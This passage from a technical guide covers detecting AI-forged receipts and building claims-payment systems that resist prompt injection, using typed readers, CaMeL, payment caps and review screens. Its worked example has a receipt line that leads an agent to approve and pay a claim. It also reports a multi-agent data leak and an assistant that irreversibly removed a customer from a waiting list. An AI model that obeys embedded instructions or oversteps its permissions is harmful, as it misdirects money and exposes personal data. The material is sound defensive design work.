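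The file format is another possible clue. Every generated picture in GPT4o-Receipt was a PNG file and every genuine one a JPEG. Compression leaves faint marks in the pixels, so a detector could separate the two groups without recognising a forgery. *TextFake* (2026), a later collection of 20,000 text-heavy images, avoids this shortcut by removing the metadata and saving every image as a JPEG at the same quality. The format can't fully explain the GPT4o-Receipt results, because all five models judged the same files and two rated real and fake pictures as almost equally realistic. But it may have helped Claude and Gemini, and only a repeat with identical formats would show by how much.

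The two groups also differed in content, as the fakes mostly imitated receipts from North American shops, while the genuine receipts came from two public collections and covered a wider range of places.

Better image models may also get the sums right. To estimate how this would affect detection, Zhang and colleagues discounted flags based only on arithmetic and kept those supported by a poor appearance or a factual mistake, such as an address in "Anytown, USA". Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840, below the score for always answering "fake". This estimate still uses the old pictures, and a newer generator might also avoid their false addresses and uneven sharpness.

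To find out what a detector adds, a company should test it on fakes that have already passed the arithmetic check in ordinary code.

### AIGDoc: results depend on the generator

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test with AIGDoc, a collection of 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generators. Some are entirely new, and others are edited versions of genuine documents. Some of the paper's co-authors work at Baidu, a Chinese technology company.

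The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, classified 70.2% of the images correctly on average. A detector that the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3%. Half the images were fake, so guessing would score 50%.

| How the fake was made | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| New document, Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| New document, GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| New document, Nano Banana 2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
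| Edited photograph, FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
| Edited photograph, Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Edited digital file, Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Edited digital file, Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |

PROBE performed very well on Seedream 4.5 but at about chance level on GPT-Image-2. Google's Nano Banana 2 was difficult for both detectors. The last two rows cover files that were created digitally and never photographed, such as a supplier's PDF invoice. Detectors trained on photographs may treat the clean background of such a file as a sign of forgery.

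Fu and colleagues also investigated why documents are harder for detectors than ordinary photographs. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects, put both through the same generators, and saved all the results as JPEGs at the same quality. The average AUC of six detectors was about 0.07 lower on the documents. They chose fairly robust detectors for this test because many older ones drop to nearly 50% accuracy after a single high-quality JPEG save.

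Detectors perform poorly on documents partly because many examine only the centre of a picture, which on a receipt may be blank paper. Traces of AI generation are easier to find around dense print. When the researchers had their own detector examine the area with the most text instead of the centre, its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.1%, and training it on documents added another 6.2 percentage points.

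Dense text also changes the scores of genuine documents. The detector B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 on areas without text and 0.214 on areas full of text to keep false alarms at 5%. A company that uses one threshold for short receipts and long invoices will probably get very different false alarm rates for the two.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 12,095 images, including receipts made with GPT-Image-2, and found that performance varied widely between types of document. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), detectors that scored well on older datasets did worse on images from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

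More encouragingly, *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2. However, the test used general images, and a claims team would need the same result on receipts.

### DocShield: combining appearance and logic

A forger can hide a visual trace and still leave a contradiction in the text, or the other way round. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Ant Group that looks for both. It reads the text, lists visual oddities, lists contradictions such as wrong sums or impossible dates, and compares the two lists. It then marks the suspicious areas and writes a report.

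DocShield was right 91.4% of the time on RealText-V1, the researchers' own collection of 5,397 images, compared with 78.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DocShield's F1 was 0.932, and it fell to 0.887 without the visual clues and to 0.812 without the logical clues, so contradictions helped more than appearance on this collection.

In the same study, Gemini and a small Qwen model both reached 99.9% accuracy on T-SROIE, a collection of altered receipts. That score can mislead because all 986 images are forged, according to counts from Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues, so a program that always answered "forged" would score 100%. When the models had to mark the altered text, the overlap with the true areas was 0.2% for Gemini, zero for Qwen and 9.1% for DocShield. A buyer should ask a vendor how many genuine documents a test included and what share of them the detector flagged as forged.

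DocShield raises false alarms on blurred or crowded pages, and it misses forgeries that look flawless and contain no contradiction, which could include the lunch receipt with one item changed and every sum recalculated. It also takes about 35 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so 100,000 receipts would take roughly 40 days. A company with one card could use it only on receipts that a faster check has already flagged.

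### Photographs of screens

When someone photographs a document on a screen, the pixel grids of the camera and the screen overlap and produce ripples called moiré patterns. The screen's refresh can also add bands. These marks don't depend on which program made the document, so a detector for them might still work when new image generators appear. But the photograph adds its own noise and compression, which can hide traces of earlier edits.

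*Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested whether such detectors work on receipts. Three models were trained on a collection of identity documents to recognise photographs of screens. Vinogradov then tested them on 497 ordinary photographs of receipts and 804 photographs of receipts shown on phone and laptop screens.

| Model | AUC on identity documents | AUC on receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.895 | 0.478 |
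| EfficientNet | 0.885 | 0.653 |
| Model built on DINOv2 | 0.871 | 0.822 |

The three models scored almost equally on identity documents, where DINOv2 was slightly behind, but DINOv2 scored highest on receipts. It may have handled crumpled paper better because it had already learned general features from a large and varied set of pictures. Even the score of 0.822 may not hold for other equipment, since the receipts were mostly black and white and the screens belonged to only five devices.

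Many honest employees photograph a screen because the taxi company or hotel sent the receipt by email. The software can ask them to forward the email or upload the PDF. A photograph of a screen is more suspicious if the claimant presents it as a photograph of a paper receipt or a damaged car.

### 450 fakes among 2,739 flags

All these tests used a far higher share of fakes than a company is likely to receive. Suppose 500 of 100,000 receipts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, the rate Gemini had in the GPT4o-Receipt test.

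- It flags 450 of the 500 fakes and misses 50.
- It also flags about 2,289 of the 99,500 genuine receipts.
- Of the 2,739 flags, 450 are right, or 16%.

Five out of six flagged employees have therefore done nothing wrong. If only 50 of the receipts were fake, 2% of the flags would be correct. With 500 fakes, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.45% for half the flags to be correct.

The 2.3% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 7 false alarms on 300 genuine receipts. The published range is 0.9% to 4.4%. With the same 90% detection, 33% of flags would be correct at the low end of that range and 9% at the high end.

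The next table applies other measured rates to the same 100,000 receipts. The last row comes from *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which tested a detector on general images, not documents.

| Judge | Fakes flagged | Genuine receipts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 404 | 2,289 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 486 | 6,965 | 7% |
| People rating appearance | 385 | 11,940 | 3% |
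| Llama 4 Scout | 57 | 1,692 | 3% |
| General image detector, AUC 0.915 | 290 | 995 | 23% |

Claude had the best F1 in the original test, but here it catches 82 more fakes than Gemini while raising three times as many false flags. The general detector has the highest share of correct flags because its threshold allows only 1% false alarms, but at that threshold it misses 42% of the fakes. An AUC of 0.915 doesn't show this because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no company could use in practice.

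A detector with a lower AUC can miss almost all forgeries at a strict threshold. If the scores of real and forged documents follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with TruFor's AUC of 0.751 would catch only about 15% of forgeries at a 2.3% false alarm rate. It would flag 75 fakes along with the 2,289 genuine receipts. With the AUC of 0.599 from the newer test, it would flag about 25 fakes.

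At almost $7 a check, the cost given earlier, reviewing all 2,739 flags in the main example would cost about $18,300, or $41 for each fake caught. That is more than the median AI fake of $32 but less than the average of about $101. For an insurer whose average fraudulent claim is around £12,000, the same detector could easily pay for itself.

### What a score may decide

A company should set the threshold according to how many false flags it can handle. If reviewers have time for 500 false flags per 100,000 receipts, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.5%. The company can run the detector on past receipts it has confirmed against merchants' records, and set the threshold so that no more than 0.5% of them score above it. This takes at least 600 receipts, by the same rule as for the audit of automatic payments. Photographs, scans and digital files each need their own threshold.

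It can then measure how many recent fakes the detector catches at that threshold, using fakes in the same file formats as the genuine documents. A new image generator can make this measurement out of date within months. For identity documents, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that even the strongest public models are unreliable on their own at strict settings when the fakes come from unfamiliar sources.

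| Result | What the software may do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Hold the claim back from automatic payment and look for outside evidence | Refuse the claim or record it as fraud |
| Low score | Continue with the other checks | Skip a check or raise the payment limit |
| Picture too small or blurred to score | Ask for the original file or a new photograph | Treat the claimant as a suspect |
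| Record in the file that names an AI generator | Send the claim to a person | Treat files without such a record as genuine |

The last row applies to records such as Content Credentials, which OpenAI attached to images from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*.

Outside evidence should suit the decision. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) gives the example of accounting staff who compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger. For a flagged lunch receipt, the software should look for a matching card transaction before a person spends ten minutes examining the picture.

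When a person reviews the claim, the software should show the marked area and the reason for the flag next to the original picture. A score of 0.87 on its own is easy to misread as an 87% chance of fraud. In the main example, 16% of flagged receipts are fake.

The claimant shouldn't see the score, which would make it easier to adjust a forged receipt between uploads.

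## Separating the reading of a document from the power to pay

Some forged receipts and embedded instructions will get past every check described so far. The damage then depends on what the software can do after it reads them. A company can limit the damage by having one model read the document, ordinary code decide whether to pay, and a separate program with no access to the document send the money.

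### The approval line in an all-purpose agent

Suppose the lunch was on a Saturday, the company pays for weekend meals only during a recorded business trip, and the employee wasn't travelling. The total of 45.36 is genuine, but the employee has added an instruction at the foot of the receipt for the software to approve the claim.

An all-purpose agent has the expense policy in its prompt, and tools for looking up trips, approving claims and sending payments. It might handle the receipt like this:

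1. The policy, the employee's note and the page image reach the model as one sequence.
2. The model reads the date and the total correctly.
3. It follows the added line and skips the trip lookup.
4. It calls the approval tool.
5. It calls the payment tool, and the employee receives $45.36.

The log shows a genuine receipt, the right amount and an approval from an authorised agent. A better model might ignore the line at step 3, but if it doesn't, nothing else in this system stops the payment.

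### The same receipt with three separate programs

In the separated design, the same receipt goes through these steps:

1. The reader, a vision-language model without tools, receives the page image and a fixed list of fields. It returns the date, currency, item prices, subtotal, tax and total.
2. Ordinary code rejects the reply if any field has the wrong type or is out of range.
3. The code fetches the employee's trips and card transactions from the company's own systems and applies the policy. It finds a Saturday without a trip and holds the claim for a person.
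4. The payment program looks for an approval record from the policy code, finds none and pays nothing.

Even if the reader obeys the added line, it cannot approve anything, because its output has no field for approval. It could still incorrectly return Friday's date, and the claim would then pass the weekend rule unless the card transaction showed Saturday.

If the model that reads the document can't act, its output can't carry instructions, and the rules use only that output and the company's own records, then the claimant's text can affect a payment only by changing the values of fields. An auditor can then ignore the model and work out the largest payment the rules allow for any permitted combination of values. With an automatic payment limit of $75, that is $75 per claim. For a model that has tools, David C puts the worst case much higher, at whatever an attacker could do with direct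 access to those tools.

### Testing the premises

The company has to switch off any web search, code execution or memory that the vendor's service gives the model that reads the documents, because a prompt telling the model not to use tools isn't enough. It also has to run the model without credentials for the claims database or the payment system. It should start a new request for each document, because a line on one receipt could otherwise change how the model reads the next.

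For the second premise, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows the model that reads the document to return only whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a fixed list. It also limits the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. The rule for receipt numbers in the earlier table of fields is looser, since 20 letters and digits are enough for a short command without spaces. If a reply fails validation, the software should try again or refer the claim. It should not ask another model to repair the raw reply, because that would pass the claimant's words to that model.

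A field can be unsafe even if its type is restricted. A true/false field can't hold a sentence, but one called "complies with policy" would still let the reader make the decision. The reader should return facts that code can check, such as the date.

The third premise fails for many expense policies. Deciding whether a meal had a business purpose may require reading the employee's note. A company can replace part of the note with choices on a form, such as a client selected from its customer database. The employee can still lie on the form but can't use it to write instructions to the software. If a rule requires judgement, a model can read the note and be allowed to hold a claim but not to release one. If an instruction in the note misleads this model, the claim must still pass the other checks.

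### What typed fields cost in three tests

Jacob and colleagues compared ordinary agents with separated ones on three tasks. For online shopping, the reader turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. For scheduling, it turned emails into a list of time slots. For software repairs, it reduced a bug report to categories, file numbers and line numbers.

| Task | Model | Tasks done, ordinary | Tasks done, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
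|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Separation did not measurably reduce performance on tasks such as scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots held everything the agent needed. In bug fixing, it reduced the number of successful repairs by about a third, because much of the useful information in a bug report is in its wording. A lunch receipt is more like the scheduling task, while a long account of a house fire is more like the bug report.

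Each task had one fixed attack with one goal, such as leaking calendar entries, and the zeros mean only that no attack achieved its goal. Jacob and colleagues point out that their method doesn't stop an attacker from getting the reader to return misleading values.

### False totals and merchant names

An instruction in the document could make the model that reads it return 74.99 instead of 45.36. A typed field accepts either number, so the earlier checks against the OCR transcript and outside records are still necessary.

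The merchant's name is harder to restrict, because the company needs it to match the card transaction and no fixed list covers every restaurant. Suppose the employee prints a sentence where the name should be, and the reader copies it into the database. The payment rules don't use it. But a month later, another agent, which can send email, reads the database to summarise spending for the finance team. It receives the sentence as text, the form in which models are most likely to follow instructions, and the sentence appears to come from the company's own records.

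Restricting the second agent to email doesn't solve the problem. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, an injected instruction can make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A safer design has the software match the name to a merchant in the card record and give later models only that merchant's reference number. If there is no match, the software can show the name to people but withhold it from other models. Notes fields need the same treatment.

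### Six published design patterns

Researchers have developed several versions of the idea behind the separated reader. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns, listed here with possible uses in claims work.

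| Pattern | How it works | Possible use | What an embedded instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | A claimant asks a chatbot for the status of a claim | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents | Record a receipt, then send a reply | Change the amount or the wording of the reply |
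| Map-reduce | A separate toolless model reads each document, and a later step combines the restricted results | A claim with 30 invoices | Distort the result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a toolless model reads the documents | An assistant for claims staff | Change a value that the first model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any documents | The same assistant, for longer tasks | Change values inside the program |
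| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a restricted request | A reply to a claimant's message | Influence the request itself |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model does everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to an attacker. Map-reduce instead gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and reports only whether the file is an invoice. The attacker can then do no more than get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting an invoice.

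Context minimisation matters to insurers because the user typing in the chat window may be the claimant, and the other patterns mostly depend on the user's request being trustworthy.

### How CaMeL works and what it guarantees

The three-program design suits a fixed procedure. An assistant that takes varied requests from claims staff needs a more flexible arrangement, and CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), provides one. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to reimburse an employee for an attached receipt:

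1. A privileged model sees the request but not the receipt. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the file, extracts the total and pays the employee.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the total, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the total with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the value.
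4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

Text on the receipt can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the receipt. The text can still change a value or influence which of the planned branches runs. If the program pays totals below $75 and refers the rest, it will pay a claim it should have referred when the quarantined model returns 74 instead of 145.

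The policies have to cover such cases, and they are hard to write for claims. Nikolaou and colleagues give this sample rule for payments:

send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted)

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. The rule against using tainted values in payments would block an attempt to redirect money, but it would also block every honest reimbursement, because the amount always comes from the claimant's receipt. A claims company would have to accept an amount once code has matched it to a card transaction, or accept unmatched amounts up to a limit. How well CaMeL protects payments therefore depends on the policy the company writes for itself.

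### CaMeL's measured cost and its gaps

In the AgentDojo simulation, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in task success in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running every agent on CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program had to anticipate every step before seeing any data.

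They also found that several protected agents can form an unprotected system. In their demonstration, one CaMeL agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained an embedded instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second put the summary into its request to the third, which took the whole request as trusted. The third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. An instruction in a merchant's name could pass through a claims system in the same way.

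The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends each request through two channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries values from documents, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The table shows attack success rates on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 tests per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
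| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second channel lowered success on the maintenance tasks by only another 3.2 points on average. Few attacks succeeded against the two strongest models even without CaMeL, but these attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 did worse against the adaptive ones described earlier.

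*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a much worse trade-off on newly generated test cases. CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were 40 cases. If so, the defences differed by only two successful attacks, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to attribute to the small sample.

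Some tasks don't fit this approach. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of tasks where the untrusted data specifies the actions, so the planning model can't know the steps without reading that data. One such task would be doing whatever a supplier's letter asks, which a claims company should refuse to automate anyway.

CaMeL's interpreter can also label a value as trusted when it shouldn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this criticism to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of how information moves through agents. Suppose a program sets a claim's status to "pay" and changes it to "hold" only if the quarantined model flags a problem. If the model flags none, the status keeps its trusted label, although the claimant's text may have determined the outcome. Starting from "hold" is safer, but the interpreter still has to track what the change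 to "pay" depended on.

Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker who sees the contents of a refused request can learn about private data, but that seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless. A message to a claimant should therefore leave out the values that triggered a refusal.

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines the whole program before it runs, and could reject a program that pays a claim before searching for duplicates. A company with a fixed claims procedure can write the program itself, putting the duplicate search before the payment, and then needs no planning model.

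### Guidance from security agencies and OWASP

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets software pay claims must therefore be able to show that each payment is low-risk, which is difficult without firm limits on the amounts.

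One of their scenarios involves a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices quickly, because the audit log shows a trusted agent at work. Several of the agencies' recommendations would limit the damage:

- Separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.
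- Check permissions at every request, not just when the system starts.
- Don't let agents change their own privileges or write to the logs.
- Have designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks for AI agents that includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. The lunch receipt's approval line combines the first two, since it changes the agent's goal and leads the agent to use a legitimate approval tool to pursue it. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks, and an agent that reads receipts needs no autonomy.

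This guidance is expert advice and doesn't measure how much each control reduces losses, but its main point is consistent with the experiments. David C likewise recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### A $75 cap that permits $3,000

A cap on each claim limits the loss from one mistake but not from a method that works repeatedly. With a cap of $75, an employee can still receive $3,000 by submitting 40 false claims. The payment program therefore also needs to limit the number of claims and their total value. The table assumes that every false claim succeeds and that the employee would otherwise submit 40 a month.

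| Limits in force | Most one employee can take in a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| $75 per claim | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| The same, and ten claims a month | $750 | $9,000 |
| The same, and $200 a month in total | $200 | $2,400 |

The monthly limit provides most of the protection, but it also affects honest employees. Four lunches at 45.36 come to 181.44, so a fifth in the same month would exceed the limit. The system should send that claim to a person rather than refuse it, and sales staff who often entertain clients may need a higher limit.

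The way the software counts can undo these limits. If a limit resets each calendar month, an employee can collect $200 on 31 March and another $200 on 1 April. A rolling 30-day period prevents this. If 40 claims arrive together and the software compares each one only with the money already paid, all of them may pass. The software should therefore reserve each claim's amount in the same database step that approves the claim. An employee might also split a $150 dinner into two $75 receipts, so claims from one merchant on one day should count together towards the cap.

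An insurer has to decide what counts as one person. The earlier ring with 30 policies could take £60,000 a year through automatic payments of £1,000. If all the policies pay into one bank account, a limit of £2,000 a year per account reduces this to £2,000. If the ring uses 30 accounts, the limit doesn't reduce the total, and the insurer has to look for shared addresses, phones or repairers.

A company-wide limit protects against a spreading trick only if many people use the trick at once. Suppose the company makes 5,000 automatic payments a month, averaging $30, for a total of $150,000. If 50 employees each take an extra $200, the total rises by $10,000, or less than 7%, which could look like a busy month. A company-wide limit is better at stopping a sudden fault, such as software that approves everything.

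### Fixed accounts, delays and reversals

Reimbursements can go to the bank account that the company already uses for an employee's salary. The agent that reads receipts then needs no field for bank details, and no text on a receipt can redirect the money. The payment program should pay suppliers only into the account on file, and changing that account should be a separate process that the agent can't start. A fixed account stops outsiders from diverting money, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee, because the money is already meant to go to that employee.

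A delay between approval and payment gives other evidence time to arrive. If the company pays reimbursements once a week, most card transactions will have appeared by then, and a duplicate search can compare all of that week's claims. The delay helps only if the software repeats its checks just before paying. Waiting a week for the price of a lunch matters little to an honest employee, but a family that needs a hotel after a flood can't wait that long, so an insurer might pay for the first night immediately and hold the rest.

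Before a payment goes out, the company can correct a mistake by cancelling the approval. Afterwards, it may have to ask the claimant for repayment or, where the law allows, deduct the amount from later pay. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

Actions other than payments can be harder to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. In a claims system, the equivalent might be deleting evidence or emailing one customer's file to another. Payment limits wouldn't prevent either, so the document agent shouldn't have the tools to do them.

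## Sending doubtful claims to human reviewers

In the separated design, code holds the Saturday lunch claim for a human reviewer, who may have only a few minutes to check it. If the screen shows only the model's summary, the line that misled the model can mislead the reviewer too.

### Which claims to refer

A referral should ask the reviewer a question that a person can answer better than the software.

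| Reason for referral | Question for the reviewer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of the total differ, even when enlarged | What does the page show? | The enlarged crop |
| The receipt and the card payment don't match | Did the employee pay the rest another way? | The employee or the merchant |
| Hidden text, or text addressed to software | What does it say, and how did it get there? | The original file |
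| The damage rating changes when writing is covered | How bad is the visible damage? | Both versions of the photograph |
| High forgery score and no outside record | Did the purchase take place? | The merchant |
| The claim exceeds a payment limit | Is the expense justified? | The policy and the employee's manager |
| Random sample of claims that passed | Did the checks miss anything? | Outside records |

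A claim that fails three checks should reach the reviewer once, with all three results. It should go to someone who can resolve the doubt. An accounts clerk can compare a receipt with a card payment, but perhaps only the employee's manager knows whether a client was at the lunch.

### What the reviewer should see

If the added line on the lunch receipt misleads the model, the model might summarise the claim as "Client lunch, 45.36, complies with policy." The summary leaves out the Saturday date and the added line, so the reviewer has no reason to look for either. The receipt could mislead a second model in the same way, so reviewers shouldn't paste it into a chatbot to save time.

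The screen should show the evidence itself:

- the original file, with any text that is in the file but not on the visible page
- the exact picture the model received, after any shrinking
- each extracted value beside a crop of the place it came from
- each failed check as a plain fact, such as "receipt 145.36, card payment 45.36"
- the outside records, or a note that the search found none

The model's summary can come last or be left out.

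### Three loan reviewers and 134 forged files

Reviewers can miss a forgery even when they examine the submitted files themselves. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (October 2026) tested this with bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files. AI agents took 47 genuine PDFs that belonged to one person and replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 forged PDFs. The agents left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged.

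The editing left some numbers inconsistent. An account number might differ between two parts of a statement, or a taxpayer number between two forms. The researchers knew about these mismatches and left them in.

Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors then each reviewed one applicant's files. They were asked for an ordinary review, including any concerns about authenticity, but nobody told them that the files were forged. They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear", 15 "suspicious" and 2 "insufficient information".

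The researchers compared each stated concern with the originals. Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern caused by an actual edit, and all 14 were about mismatched identifiers.

| Mismatch in the reviewed file | Judgements | Supported concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only with another file | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

None of the reviewers' concerns about appearance matched a real edit. In seven judgements on savings statements, reviewers thought the page looked cropped or the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. Three other "suspicious" judgements were prompted by unusual but genuine contents, such as an empty account.

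The study had only three reviewers, so it can't separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the files that reviewer received. Every file was forged, so it can't show how often reviewers would suspect a genuine one. Reviewers were paid $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which is roughly one to four minutes per file, and nobody recorded the actual time. The study comes from Scam AI, whose sales benefit if human review looks weak. The forgeries didn't change the amounts, so the study doesn't show how well reviewers catch an altered total.

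The low rate for mismatches between files is still useful for designing a review screen. Code can easily compare account numbers across 40 documents, which is tedious for a person. The software should find the mismatches and leave the reviewer to explain them, since an honest applicant can have several accounts, and banks differ in which digits they hide when they print an account number.

### Reviewers who follow the software

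Reviewers who see the software's findings may accept them without checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and other fields outside claims handling, so the percentages found there don't apply directly to claims reviewers.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

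A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 made a correct answer wrong, which is about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The lower rate may be partly because the experts made their own judgement first.

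Reviewers may also be less prone to automation bias when the work is familiar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the advice, and the same may be true of a claims reviewer with a daily quota.

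The design of the screen can make reviewers more likely to check the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations sometimes made people rely on the software too much, but they helped when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A cropped image of the printed total makes checking easy in this way, unlike a paragraph of confident reasoning about the claim.

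When a total is disputed, the reviewer can type in the figure from the picture before seeing the software's reading. For the whole claim, the reviewer can look at the failed checks and records, make a provisional decision, and only then see any recommendation.

Disagreeing with the software should take a reviewer no more work than agreeing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If reviewers must write a justification to overrule the software but can accept its recommendation with one click, they will accept too many recommendations.

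### 274 hours of flags

The forgery detector in the earlier example flagged 2,739 of 100,000 receipts, of which 450 were fake. At six minutes each, reviewing all the flagged receipts takes one person about 274 hours, or 39 seven-hour working days, and costs almost $11,000 at $40 an hour.

Sorting the flags first can remove much of this work. Suppose code finds a matching card payment for 80% of the genuine receipts and 10% of the fakes. A fake can match if, for example, the employee recreated a lost receipt with the right total. Suppose also that one receipt in five is large, averaging $300, and the rest average $40. The fakes then average $92, close to AppZen's figure of about $101.

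| Group | Flags | Fakes | Review time | Value of fakes | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card match, large | 173 | 81 | 17 hours | $24,300 | $1,405 |
| No card match, small | 690 | 324 | 69 hours | $12,960 | $188 |
| Card match, large | 375 | 9 | 38 hours | $2,700 | $72 |
| Card match, small | 1,501 | 36 | 150 hours | $1,440 | $10 |

The first two groups contain 90% of the value of the fakes and take 86 hours to review. The last group takes more than half of the total time, and each hour of review there costs $40 and finds $10 of fakes. The company could pay those claims and review only a small random sample, in case the assumptions are wrong.

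The ranking depends on both columns of evidence. Sorting by amount alone would put the 375 large receipts with a card match ahead of the 690 small receipts without one, although only nine of the 375 are fake. Sorting by the detector's score alone would ignore the card record, which is usually much better evidence than how the picture looks.

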